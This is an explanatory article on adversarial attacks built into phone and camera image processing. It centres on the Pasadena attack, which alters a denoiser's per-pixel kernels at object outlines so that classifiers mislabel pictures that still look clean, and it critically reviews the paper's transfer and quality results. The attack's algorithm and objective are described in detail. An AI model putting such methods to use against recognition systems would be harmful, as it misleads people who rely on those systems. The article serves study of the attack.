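# Adversarial attacks hidden in the image denoising and post-processing of cameras and phones

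## What happens to a picture between the sensor and the recognition model?

An adversarial attack on image processing manipulates the automatic clean-up that a phone or camera gives a photograph, so that a computer program misreads the picture but a person notices nothing wrong. The subject centres on denoising, which removes the grain from pictures taken in poor light. Since 2020, researchers have shown that altering this step can make a picture look better than the original while causing a classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, to get it wrong.

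Almost every photograph is processed before it reaches a person or a program. The sensor's unprocessed readings are called the RAW image. The image signal processor, or ISP, is the hardware and software that turns them into a viewable colour picture. The ISP's steps and any later automatic corrections make up the pipeline. The picture may then go to a downstream model, such as a classifier, a face recogniser or a car's pedestrian detector, and often no person sees it. In *Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) cite video hosting firms for the estimate that people review less than 1% of recorded surveillance video. They also found that a model trained on ordinary colour pictures can fail badly on RAW images, so most existing models depend on the pipeline.

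### Where the noise comes from

When a phone photographs a stop sign at night, light falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells, one for each pixel. Each cell turns the light into electric charge. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of a typical phone sensor as 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for a full-frame camera, and estimates that a phone's narrow lens opening lets in about a hundredth as much light.

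Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that lands on a cell during one exposure varies at random even when the scene stays still. This is shot noise. It follows the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a cell that should receive 10,000 photons typically misses by 100, or 1%. A cell in the dark background that should receive 25 typically misses by 5, which is 20%. Read noise comes on top: errors from the sensor's electronics, about the same size whether the cell is bright or dark. Mildenhall, Barron and colleagues (2017), in *Burst Denoising with Kernel Prediction Networks*, put both into one line:

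x ~ N(y, σᵣ² + σₛ·y)

Here y is the true brightness of the pixel, x is the reading, and N is a bell curve with mean y and the variance given after the comma. In that variance, σᵣ² is the read noise and σₛ·y is the shot noise, which grows with the light. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) gives a fuller model that adds stray electrons, which depend on the sensor's temperature, the limit on how much charge a cell can hold, and the rounding when the reading becomes a digital number. In low light, phones multiply the readings (a higher ISO setting), which amplifies the noise along with the signal.

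Each cell also sits under a colour filter that lets through only red, green or blue. The filters form a repeating mosaic called the Bayer pattern, which is half green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. So the RAW image of the stop sign is a speckled grid with one number per pixel.

### From RAW image to JPEG

At night, a phone usually takes a burst of exposures, aligns the frames and merges them. If nothing moves, averaging N equal exposures divides the noise by the square root of N, so eight frames cut it to about a third. To handle motion, HDR+, the method Google built into its Nexus and Pixel phones, relies more on a single reference frame wherever the other frames differ too much from it.

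In the sequence Delbracio and colleagues describe, the ISP then subtracts the small reading that a cell produces in total darkness, fills in defective cells from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where less light falls. The next step, demosaicking, uses the surrounding cells to estimate the two colours that each cell did not measure, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates. White balance divides out the colour of the street lamp, so that the sign's white letters come out white and not orange. The ISP then converts the sensor's own reds, greens and blues to standard ones, applies the maker's preferred look, and uses a tone curve to compress the sensor's range of brightness into what a screen can show.

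Part of that curve is gamma correction. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) gives it the form p′ = A·p^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, which brightens dark tones far more than bright ones. Under sRGB, the standard curve for screens, a pixel at 1% of full brightness goes to about 10%, and small differences around that level, where most pixels in a night picture are, grow by a factor of about six.

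Sharpening makes edges crisper. The usual recipe, unsharp masking, blurs a copy of the picture u, subtracts the copy from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds a fraction κ of that detail back:

sharpened u = u + κ·(u − blurred u)

Restoring fine detail also brings back leftover noise, because that noise is fine detail too. Finally, JPEG compression splits the picture into coarse and fine patterns of variation and rounds their strengths, which removes much of the finest detail.

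Denoising has no fixed place in this order. Delbracio and colleagues place it after the colour steps but note that some ISPs denoise before them, or both before and after. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists it near the start, on the RAW data. The position matters to an attacker because the gamma curve, sharpening and compression can amplify or erase a change introduced by an earlier step. After the picture leaves the camera, a program usually rescales it for the model, because most networks take inputs of a fixed size (Li and Chen, 2022, *Adversarial RAW*).

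### How a denoiser works

The red face of the sign should be one even colour, and the noise pushes some of its pixels up and others down. Averaging neighbours cancels much of this. In general form, the new value of a pixel is a weighted sum of old values,

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1,

and the set of weights is the kernel. Denoisers of this family differ in how they choose it.

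A Gaussian filter weights neighbouring pixels by distance alone, in the same proportions everywhere in the picture, so it reduces grain but also blurs edges. If three neighbouring pixels at the rim of a white letter read 54, 47 and 200, an even average would set the middle one to 100, a tone found on neither side of the edge. The bilateral filter multiplies each weight by a second factor, exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²/h²), which shrinks as the difference in brightness grows. With h = 20, the pixel at 54 keeps 88% of its weight and the pixel at 200 keeps practically none, so the middle pixel becomes 50 and the edge stays sharp. Non-local means compares whole patches instead of single pixels, so it can average one stretch of the letter's edge with another that looks the same.

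A neural network can also produce the kernel. Mildenhall and colleagues trained one that takes a burst of eight frames plus an estimate of the noise and puts out, for every pixel of the finished picture, a separate 5-by-5 grid of weights for each frame:

Ŷᵖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ⟨fᵢᵖ, Vᵖ(Xᵢ)⟩

Vᵖ(Xᵢ) is the 5-by-5 neighbourhood of pixel p in frame i, fᵢᵖ is the kernel for that neighbourhood, and N is the number of frames. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two grids entry by entry and adding the products. Some kernel weights may be negative, and they need not sum to one.

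That makes 200 weights per pixel, or 2.4 billion for a 12-megapixel picture. Nobody chooses these weights by hand or could check them one by one. Many slightly different sets of weights would clean the picture about equally well, and the adversarial denoiser Pasadena exploits this.

### PSNR and SSIM

To score a denoiser, researchers commonly take a clean picture, add noise, run the denoiser and compare its output with the clean reference. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one picture from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. Then

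PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

in decibels, where MAX is the highest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary picture. Higher means closer to the reference. If every pixel is off by one step the PSNR is about 48 decibels, and if every pixel is off by five steps it is about 34.

SSIM, structural similarity, compares the two pictures window by window, in brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

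Within one small window, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the two pictures, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances. The covariance σ₁₂ is large when both pictures turn light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole picture is the average over its windows, and a score of 1 means the two pictures are identical.

At the strongest noise level within its training range, the network of Mildenhall and colleagues raised the PSNR of a noisy frame from 19.8 to 31.2 decibels and its SSIM from 0.37 to 0.86. This cut the typical brightness error from about 10% of the full range to just under 3%. Simply averaging the burst reached only 22.6 decibels and 0.43. The bursts were synthetic and greyscale, so these results are weak evidence of how well the network would work on any particular phone. Both scores only measure how close a picture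 is to a reference image, without using a recognition model, so a picture can gain 11 decibels and still make a classifier fail.

### What runs on phones in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Delbracio and colleagues wrote that neural denoisers gave the best results but were not yet practical on phones, because they needed too much computation and sometimes produced unrealistic artefacts. The network just described processed 0.7 megapixels a second on a desktop graphics card.

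Apple (2025) says the iPhone 17 Pro's image pipeline uses more machine learning than before to preserve detail, reduce noise and improve colour. Lux, a developer of camera apps, reports from Apple's keynote that the pipeline also uses deep learning for demosaicking. Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro in September, and Engadget's *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro camera innovations went well beyond megapixels and AI* quotes the company on the phone's "new computational imaging pipeline". Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* lists Photonic Engine, Deep Fusion and Smart HDR 5 for the front camera, but an outsider can't tell from these brand names which network does what.

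Google has added a generative step to its phone cameras. *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes the Pixel 10 Pro's Pro Res Zoom as the first diffusion model to run in Google's camera app. A diffusion model builds plausible detail step by step from noise, and some of that detail may not have been in the scene. Google's *Powerful and proactive* calls the model the largest ever used in the Pixel camera. Android Authority showed a 100x zoom picture of a passenger jet with an engine detached from its wing, and reports that Google does not apply the model to people. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) credits a new chip and the "latest imaging models" for the Pixel 11 Pro's zoom of up to 120x. Zack's *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch* describes a mode that can crop and unblur pictures automatically.

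Users can switch off some of this processing, depending on the feature. Google's *Take high-quality photos on your Pixel phone or tablet* lists an "Off" setting for face retouching, and above 30x zoom the Pixel 10 Pro saves two pictures, one with generative AI and one without. The zoom model comes pre-installed on some phones and is downloaded on others, and users can let it update automatically over Wi-Fi. BGR's *5 Hidden Google Pixel Features That Can Make Your Photos Even Better* explains how to turn off the automatic night mode. Zack writes that Google made some of the Pixel 11's optional photo styles by merging fewer frames.

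None of these settings turns off ordinary noise reduction. Google's *Change your Camera app settings* describes the closest workaround, which is to save a RAW file alongside the JPEG. An app or recognition service that receives only the JPEG cannot avoid the camera's processing, even if the file is signed and includes a record of how the camera made it.

### Why tiny changes can move a model's score

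An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, chosen by optimisation, that makes a model give a wrong answer. It can be too faint to see because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the model's output. For example, a simple model might compute a score for "stop sign" by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the products. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001, and an attacker lowers each value by one step out of 255 where its weight is positive and raises it by one step where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15 points. If "stop sign" was ahead of the next label by 5 points, the model no longer chooses it.

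Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score because its positive and negative effects largely cancel. The score typically moves by about 0.04 points, which is 0.0001 times 388, the square root of 150,528. Yet both altered pictures have the same PSNR, 48 decibels.

For small enough changes, many real networks behave much like a simple sum whose weights depend on the picture. The weights come from the gradient, a list of how much the score would change for a small change in each pixel. Li and Chen credit Goodfellow and colleagues with the argument that adversarial examples result from this kind of linearity in very many dimensions.

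In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model and compute the gradient. A black-box attacker can only send pictures and read the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe two common black-box methods, which are to estimate the gradient from many queries or to train a substitute model and attack that instead. The substitute is useful only because of transfer, the tendency of an attack computed on one model to fool another.

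A pipeline can also be a black box. Zhang and colleagues note that the units in a hardware ISP are proprietary, behave in ways users don't know, and provide no gradient. To get around this, Li and Chen trained a network to imitate the ISP and took the gradient from that network.

An attack's success rate is the share of pictures on which it changes the model's answer as intended, either to any wrong label or to one particular label. The count should leave out noisy pictures that the model misreads even without the attack. If a model already misreads 200 of 1,000 noisy pictures, and the attack makes it misread 400 of the other 800, the success rate is 50%. Counting the 200 as successes would raise it to 60%, even though the attack didn't cause those errors.

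### What the attacker has to change

An attacker may change a processing step so that it adds the perturbation while doing its normal work. The scene and the RAW image remain ordinary. Pasadena describes an attack of this kind. The result is a manipulated pipeline, whereas an honest pipeline runs as its maker published it. The attacker needs access to the device's software or to whatever later program corrects the picture. The change can be detected in principle, because the same RAW image would give a different result in the honest pipeline.

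Other attackers leave the pipeline alone and change its input. They can alter the scene, for example with a printed pattern on the stop sign, or they can alter the RAW image. Li and Chen computed RAW images that an unmodified pipeline turned into normal-looking pictures. Each picture became a picture of something else when a program shrank it to the model's input size. Inspecting the camera's code would not reveal such an attack.

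A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a feature of the input, called the trigger, switches on. Li and Chen describe early backdoors whose triggers were small, meaningless patches. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test on ordinary pictures can miss the backdoor. The line between a backdoor and a changed processing step is not sharp, because parts of a phone's pipeline are now neural networks. Training a backdoor into a neural denoiser, for example, also changes a processing step.

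## How can a denoiser clean a picture and fool a classifier at the same time?

A classifier recognises the moped in a grainy iPhone XS photograph with 21.7% confidence. Ordinary denoising removes grain and raises the confidence to 23.1%. An altered version of the denoising step also removes grain, but the classifier then labels the picture "comic book". The example comes from *Pasadena* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2020), short for "Perceptually Aware and Stealthy Adversarial Denoise Attack", the paper that introduced adversarial denoising. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia* in 2022.

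A label can rank first with only 21.7% confidence because the classifier divides 100% among many possible labels. An answer with such low confidence is also easier for the attack to overturn than a near-certain one. The attack pushes the classifier away from its first answer, and any other label counts as success, so nobody chose "comic book" in advance.

### Two kernels for every pixel

The attack uses the kernel-predicting network that Mildenhall and colleagues built for bursts of photos, but gives it a single noisy picture. The first half of the network condenses the picture into a coarse description, and the second half expands it back to full size, while shortcuts between the halves carry fine detail across. With one 5-by-5 kernel per pixel, a 224-by-224-pixel picture needs about 1.25 million weights.

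Training such a network requires matching pairs of noisy and clean pictures, which are hard to photograph. Mildenhall and colleagues made theirs from images on the internet. They shifted copies of each image by up to two pixels to imitate a shaking hand, with occasional larger shifts to imitate failed alignment. They then undid the gamma curve and added shot and read noise. Over a million training steps, the network learned to produce weights that brought its output close to the clean original.

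Mildenhall and colleagues also gave the network false noise estimates to show how much the kernels for one burst can vary. When the estimate was too low, the network put all the weight on one pixel of the reference frame, and that frame came out unchanged. When it was too high, the network spread the weight over more neighbouring pixels, and the result was smoother. A camera maker could justify many settings between these extremes.

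Cheng and colleagues keep the network's kernel, which they call the denoising kernel, and add a second, adversarial kernel for the same neighbours. If d₁ … dₙ are the denoising weights and a₁ … aₙ the adversarial ones, the new value of the pixel is

ŷ = M · (a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ) + (1 − M) · (d₁y₁ + … + dₙyₙ)

Each pixel has its own weight M, between 0 and 1, and these weights together form the weight map. A pixel gets ordinary denoising if M is 0 and only the adversarial kernel if M is 1.

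If a pixel's neighbourhood has just three values, 96, 104 and 100, equal weights give 100. Adversarial weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give 48 + 20.8 + 30 = 98.8. With M = 0.5, the pixel ends up halfway between these two results, at 99.4.

That shift is hard to tell from ordinary smoothing, partly because the two kernels blend into a single one, with weights of roughly 0.417, 0.267 and 0.317, that a slightly different denoiser could have produced. The shift is also much smaller than the error left by ordinary denoising. Cheng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 25.5 brightness levels, out of 255, to most of their test pictures. Even an equal average over 25 neighbouring pixels of the same true brightness would typically be off by about 5 levels, while the adversarial shift in the example is 0.6. Someone who has only the finished picture doesn't know the true brightness, so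 they can't separate one error from the other. But the leftover noise largely cancels out in the classifier's score, while the attack's shifts add up.

Pasadena can change a pixel by much more than the 0.6 levels in this example, because it has no cap on the change to each pixel. Attacks that add a perturbation usually have one, for instance 8 levels.

### How the attack chooses the weights

The attack looks for the adversarial kernels and the weight map that make this quantity as large as possible:

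λ · J₁ − γ · J₂

J₁ is the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the original label. J₂ measures how far the adversarial kernels have moved from the denoising kernels. In the main experiments λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, so fooling the classifier counts for much more than staying close to ordinary denoising. A lower λ gives a cleaner picture and a weaker attack.

This objective doesn't use a clean picture. An attacker inside a phone wouldn't have one, because the camera recorded only the noisy version. The attack instead uses the denoising kernels as a stand-in for good image quality, so the result can be only as clean as those kernels allow.

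To increase J₁, the attack needs to know how the loss responds to each weight. Calculus gives the answer as a product:

effect of weight aᵢ on J₁ = (effect of the pixel on J₁) · M · yᵢ

The first factor comes from the classifier's gradient, so this is a white-box attack. The last factor is the brightness of the neighbour the weight belongs to.

Away from edges, all the neighbours of a pixel have similar brightness. If a brighter pixel would increase the loss, this formula raises all the weights by nearly the same amount. Their sum grows, so the pixel becomes brighter without much change in how its neighbours are mixed. A 1% increase in the sum would brighten the pixel in the three-value example by about one level. The published algorithm has no step that brings the sum back to one. In smooth areas, the attack as written could therefore act much like an ordinary added perturbation, limited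 only by J₂ and a low M.

The only constraint Cheng and colleagues state is on the size of the kernel. They write it as ‖a‖₀ ≤ ε, where ‖a‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, and set ε to 5. Taken literally, this allows five nonzero weights per pixel. But they also call ε the kernel size, and in the network they start from, a kernel size of 5 means a 5-by-5 grid.

An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020), introduced the idea of attacking through kernels. Its attack did require the weights to add up to one, and the pixel's own weight to be the largest. When the team optimised every pixel's kernel independently, the attack worked well but the pictures looked noisy. They solved this by using one kernel for the whole main object and another for the whole background, which looks like motion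 blur. Blurring doesn't help an attacker who wants a cleaner picture. Pasadena instead starts from kernels that already denoise, and concentrates its changes on the outlines of objects.

### Why it concentrates on outlines

In a test picture of a panda, the attack changes the boundary between the black and white areas but leaves the denoised face and body unchanged. The classifier then labels the picture "bobtail", a breed of dog. Cheng and colleagues say they target outlines because outlines take up little of the picture, so most of it keeps its ordinary denoising, and because outlines carry much of the information about what the object is.

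Another reason is arithmetic, provided the weights sum to one. In an even area every neighbour has the same value, so redistributing the weights can't change the average. In a neighbourhood of 96, 104 and 100, moving 0.05 of the weight from the darkest pixel to the brightest changes the result by 0.4 levels. At the edge of a white letter, where the neighbours are 54, 47 and 200, moving the same weight from the pixel at 54 to the one at 200 changes it by 7.3 levels. The kernel changes by the same amount in both cases, so J₂ hardly differs between them. A person is also less likely to notice a change of 7 levels next to a jump of about 150 than on an even surface.

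Restricting the attack to outlines limits its effect, because it can change fewer pixels. In the simple stop-sign model described earlier, changing every value by one level moved the score by about 15 points. If outlines cover a tenth of the picture, changing only their values by one level moves the score by about 1.5 points. To overcome a lead of 5 points, each outline value would have to shift by more than 3 levels, unless the model is more sensitive to outlines than to the rest of the picture. Cheng and colleagues think it is, and call the outlines vulnerable regions.

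They find the outlines with a neural edge detector from *Bi-Directional Cascade Network for Perceptual Edge Detection* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). People had traced the edges in its training photographs by hand, so it learned to mark the boundaries that people consider important and ignore accidental changes in brightness. Its blocks work at different scales. In a picture of a zebra, the early blocks pick up detail on the animal's body, while the deeper ones suppress that detail and respond to larger shapes. Each scale produces an edge map, which records how strongly the detector responds to an edge at each pixel.

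The attack combines the edge maps into the weight map:

M = sigmoid(w₁E₁ + … + w_L·E_L − θ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here E₁ … E_L are the edge strengths at the pixel on L scales, w₁ … w_L are the scales' weights, and θ is a threshold, 0.45 by default. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. M is 0.5, as in the example above, when the pixel's combined edge strength equals the threshold. The optimisation adjusts the scale weights along with the kernels, so it can give more weight to fine detail in one picture and to large outlines in another. Cheng and colleagues argue that tuning M freely for each pixel would not keep the attack sparse and tied to recognisable shapes.

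As printed, the formula only weakly separates edges from areas without them. With θ at 0.45, a pixel where no scale shows an edge still gets M = 0.39. If the scale weights add up to one, as they do at the start, a pixel with a full-strength edge on every scale gets only 0.63. The map therefore makes the attack stronger at outlines but doesn't turn it off elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues describe the panda's face and body as still denoised, so their software may use a steeper curve or a cut-off, or the adversarial kernels may barely change in those areas.

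The choice of detector also affects how well the changes stay hidden. Cheng and colleagues tried the Canny operator, a much older method that detects sudden changes in brightness. In a picture with a tiled roof, the version using Canny changed the sky as well as the tiles, while the version using the neural detector changed only the tiles. This is probably because strong grain also produces sudden changes in brightness.

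### The algorithm

For each photograph, the attack runs through these steps:

1. The denoising network computes the denoising kernels for the noisy picture, and the edge detector computes the edge maps.
2. The attack copies the denoising kernels to use as the first adversarial kernels. It picks random scale weights that add up to one and records the classifier's answer for the noisy picture.
3. It computes how the objective responds to each kernel weight and each scale weight, multiplies these responses by a step size of 0.1 and adds them to the weights.
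4. It recomputes the weight map, blends the two kernels at every pixel and produces a new picture.
5. It gives this picture to the classifier. If the answer differs from the recorded one, the attack stops and puts out the picture. Otherwise it goes back to step 3, up to a limit of 10 rounds.

The two kernels are identical at first, so the attack starts from the ordinary denoised picture whatever the weight map looks like, and the scale weights have no effect in the first round. Where the adversarial kernel applies matters only once the two kernels differ.

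The attack doesn't need a human to label the photograph, because it treats the classifier's label for the noisy picture as correct. If that label is wrong, the attack pushes the classifier away from a mistake and could accidentally produce the right label. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the classifier labels every noisy picture correctly.

Stopping at the first wrong answer limits the damage to the picture, but the new label may have only a narrow lead over the old one. A later step in the pipeline, such as JPEG compression, could undo that lead, and nothing in the objective prevents this.

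The procedure produces one altered picture and does not change the denoising network's parameters. The kernels are specific to that photograph's pixels and to a particular classifier's gradients. If the owner steps to the left and photographs the moped again, the neighbouring pixels and the gradients are different, so the attack has to start over.

To use *Pasadena*, an attacker would need software that runs the denoising network and the edge detector on every photograph, then does up to 10 rounds of gradient computation through a classifier. The method doesn't produce an altered denoiser that someone could install once and leave running. Some other kinds of attack need no computation per picture.

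The method also assumes that the denoiser uses kernels. Mildenhall and colleagues trained a second network that outputs pixel values directly, and at the strongest noise level in the training range it scored 30.7 decibels, against 31.2 for the kernel version. Such a denoiser cleans almost as well but has no kernels for the attack to adjust. An attacker who controls the software could get around this by using a different denoiser. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their network with a plain Gaussian filter, they still fooled the classifier under attack almost every time, although the pictures were less clean.

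### Why might mixing neighbours transfer better than added noise?

A black-box attacker who works from a substitute model depends on transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that their pictures transferred more often than those of standard attacks, which add a perturbation to the picture. They suggest this is partly because a kernel computes each new value from several neighbouring pixels, whereas an added perturbation changes each pixel independently. They think combining pixels "makes more pixels contribute to the distortions of high-level features", the patterns that later layers of a network respond to, such as a wheel or an ear. Different classifiers may rely on similar patterns, so distorting them could fool several models at once.

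This is a hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues vary the denoiser and the edge detector in their experiments, but don't isolate the effect of mixing. Their weights don't have to sum to one, so the attack can also change a pixel's brightness while barely changing the mixture.

The earlier work by Guo and colleagues gives the hypothesis only partial support. Its weights did sum to one, so the attack did consist of mixing. They computed it on Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, and tested the pictures on three other ordinary classifiers, which it fooled on 65.5% to 71.2% of the pictures. The best noise-adding attack against each of the three reached 69.2% to 75.2%, so mixing had no advantage. On four classifiers with defences, the kernel attack succeeded on 63.1% to 72.5% of the pictures and the best noise-adding attacks on only 37.4% to 47.1%. Those defences mainly target added noise, which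 may explain the gap better than any general tendency of mixed pixels to fool other classifiers.

Some of the apparent transfer may also come from plain damage to the picture. In the same tests, a strong Gaussian blur that nobody had optimised against any model fooled the three ordinary classifiers on 18.4% to 26.1% of the pictures. A kernel attack that blurs away useful detail will cause some errors in every classifier.

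Another possible explanation is that smoother perturbations transfer better. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites several studies that found this for low-frequency perturbations, which vary gradually across the picture. According to *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), attacks that change pixels directly tend to exploit fine, high-frequency detail and transfer poorly between different types of network. A denoiser removes fine detail, so its adversarial version might leave a smoother perturbation.

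But kernels that vary from pixel to pixel can also produce fine-grained changes, and the independently optimised kernels of Guo and colleagues did look like noise. Cheng and colleagues tested versions of the standard attacks with Gaussian-smoothed perturbations, and these did not consistently transfer better than the unsmoothed versions, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the results either.

Guo and colleagues also studied transfer by looking for the part of a picture that causes the error. For each of four classifiers, they searched for a small region of the attacked picture that lowers the score of the correct label when pasted into the original. For their motion-blur attack, the four classifiers gave similar regions. The regions agreed less for two basic noise-adding attacks, which also transferred less well. This fits the idea that kernel attacks damage features that several models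 share, but it is only a correlation, and the comparison left out the noise-adding attacks that transferred best. A direct test of the mixing hypothesis would change the same outlines by the same average amount, once by mixing neighbouring pixels and once by adding an equally smooth perturbation. It would then compare how often each version fools an unseen classifier.

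## How well did the adversarial denoiser work, and what was not tested?

With full access to a classifier, Pasadena changed the classifier's answer on practically every noisy picture, and it could do this while leaving the picture cleaner than before. In Cheng and colleagues' main tests, the altered pictures also had a 73% to 81% success rate against classifiers that the attack had not used. But those tests used a strong attack setting, which probably left the pictures no cleaner than the noisy originals. All the tests used artificial noise on finished colour pictures, and none involved a phone.

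### The test pictures and the rival attacks

Most of the tests used the DEV set, a collection of pictures from an adversarial-attack competition at the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A second set came from a 2021 competition at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Both sets suit classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or the 25.5 brightness levels mentioned earlier. This noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas.

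Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet50, all designs from 2015 and 2016. To measure transfer, they computed the attack on one of the Inception classifiers and tested the resulting pictures on the other three classifiers. The Inception classifiers belong to one family, so an attack that transfers among them may only show that related designs share weaknesses.

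The paper compares Pasadena with eight attacks that add a perturbation. Six are FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, and its variants. FGSM shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. MIFGSM does this in many small steps with momentum, and DIM also resizes the picture at random along the way so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. TIFGSM, TIMIFGSM and TIDIM are versions of these three with a smoothed gradient. All six could change a pixel value by at most 8 levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest overall change that fools the classifier. The sparse attack (SA) changes only a limited number of pixels, 10,000 in the main test.

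Each attack ran once on the noisy picture and once on a picture that Pasadena's denoising network had cleaned without adding an attack. Denoising first and then attacking is the harder comparison for Pasadena, because it also produces a cleaner picture and an attacker who controls the pipeline could install it just as easily.

The table gives success rates, in percent, for some of the attacks computed on Inception-v3.

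| Attack | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 95.6 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 25.1 |
| C&W | 99.5 | 23.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| FGSM | 89.5 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| DIM | 94.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| TIDIM | 91.7 | 39.8 | 35.0 | 54.6 |
| Denoising, then C&W | 100.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Denoising, then TIDIM | 93.4 | 24.4 | 16.4 | 73.6 |
| Pasadena | 100.0 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 78.2 |

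Several attacks come close to 100% white-box success, so that measure hardly separates them. Pasadena stands out in how well it transfers to unseen classifiers. Cheng and colleagues name DIM as the best noise-adding rival, with transfer success of 48.3% to 52.3%. TIDIM did slightly better than DIM on ResNet50, but Pasadena still led by more than 20 points on all three unseen classifiers. When the team computed the attacks on Inception-ResNet-v2 instead, DIM improved to 60.4% to 63.1%, and Pasadena's lead shrank to 15 to 21 points.

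Pasadena's lead is less uniform against attacks that denoise first. Cheng and colleagues write that Pasadena has the highest transferability for all the classifiers, but their results contain an exception. When the attacks were computed on Inception-ResNet-v2, denoising followed by TIDIM fooled ResNet50 on 81.6% of the pictures, and Pasadena fooled it on 81.0%. Denoising followed by TIDIM was much less successful than Pasadena on the Inception classifiers.

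### Were the rivals at full strength?

Pasadena did even better on the CVPR pictures. When computed on Inception-v3, it fooled Inception-v4 on 86.3% of them, compared with 37.5% for the best rival. But DIM's transfer rate to Inception-v4 fell from 48.3% on the DEV pictures to 15.4% on this set, although the stated limit of 8 levels was the same. Plain FGSM, the crudest of the eight methods, beat DIM by 22 points. The paper doesn't explain these results. The iterative attacks may have run with different settings, or stopped as soon as they fooled the classifier they were computed on. Either would exaggerate Pasadena's advantage on this set.

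Noise-adding attacks can transfer much better than they did in the Pasadena tests, which is another reason for caution. In the motion-blur experiments by Guo and colleagues, the best noise-adding attacks transferred to ordinary classifiers almost as well as Pasadena did in its tests. Those experiments used different settings and no added sensor noise, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Cheng and colleagues matched the attacks by the quality of the finished picture, which favours Pasadena over attacks that start from the noisy picture. Those attacks made small changes to an already poor picture, since a perturbation of up to 8 levels adds little to noise of 25.5 levels. Pasadena started from a denoised picture, so it could make larger changes before the quality fell as low as theirs.

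In the comparison where pictures were denoised before the attack, the researchers strengthened C&W and SA until the quality was similar. The other six attacks apparently kept their limit of 8 levels. A change that small probably leaves a denoised picture's quality well above Pasadena's, so these six could have been made stronger too. A fairer test would raise each rival's limit until all the pictures had the same SSIM, and then compare transfer.

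### How clean were the pictures?

Pasadena can denoise a picture and fool the classifier it was computed on at the same time. At an SSIM of about 0.6, it changed that classifier's answer on 100% of the DEV pictures. The six FGSM-type attacks, applied after ordinary denoising to pictures of similar quality, succeeded on 40% to 98%.

For the transfer tests, Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold in the weight map from its default of 0.45 to 0.05. According to the printed formula, a pixel with no edge nearby then gets 49% of its value from the adversarial kernel instead of 39%. The change strengthens the attack across the whole picture and lowers the average SSIM to about 0.4.

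Cheng and colleagues show the noisy input's average SSIM only as a line in their charts, but their other results allow an estimate. They report that noise-adding attacks always lower the noisy picture's SSIM and also end up near 0.4, so the untouched noisy picture must have scored somewhat higher. If a perturbation of 8 levels adds 64 to a noise variance of 650, and the result scores 0.40, a rough calculation from the SSIM formula puts the untouched picture at about 0.42. So by this measure, the pictures that transferred so well were about as far from the clean reference as the noisy ones, and possibly further.

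Pasadena produced cleaner pictures and often fooled unseen classifiers, but the main transfer tests don't show that it did both with the same picture. This weakens the paper's main claim. Some intermediate setting may well achieve both, but to find out, Cheng and colleagues would have had to report transfer at an SSIM of 0.5 or 0.6 as well.

An attacker with white-box access might not need Pasadena. At a success rate of around 96%, ordinary denoising followed by C&W or SA gave better quality scores than Pasadena. Cheng and colleagues reply that these pictures look worse than one would expect from their scores. They see obvious noise textures in the C&W pictures, and in the panda example SA visibly disturbs the animal's face, even though that picture has the highest SSIM. They may be right, but if so, a high SSIM is poor evidence that a change is hard to see, including in Pasadena's pictures.

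A third score, BRISQUE, rates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to a clean reference. It has a similar weakness. When TIFGSM, TIMIFGSM and TIDIM ran at low strength, their smoothed perturbations improved the score of a noisy picture without removing its noise.

### How many errors did the attack cause?

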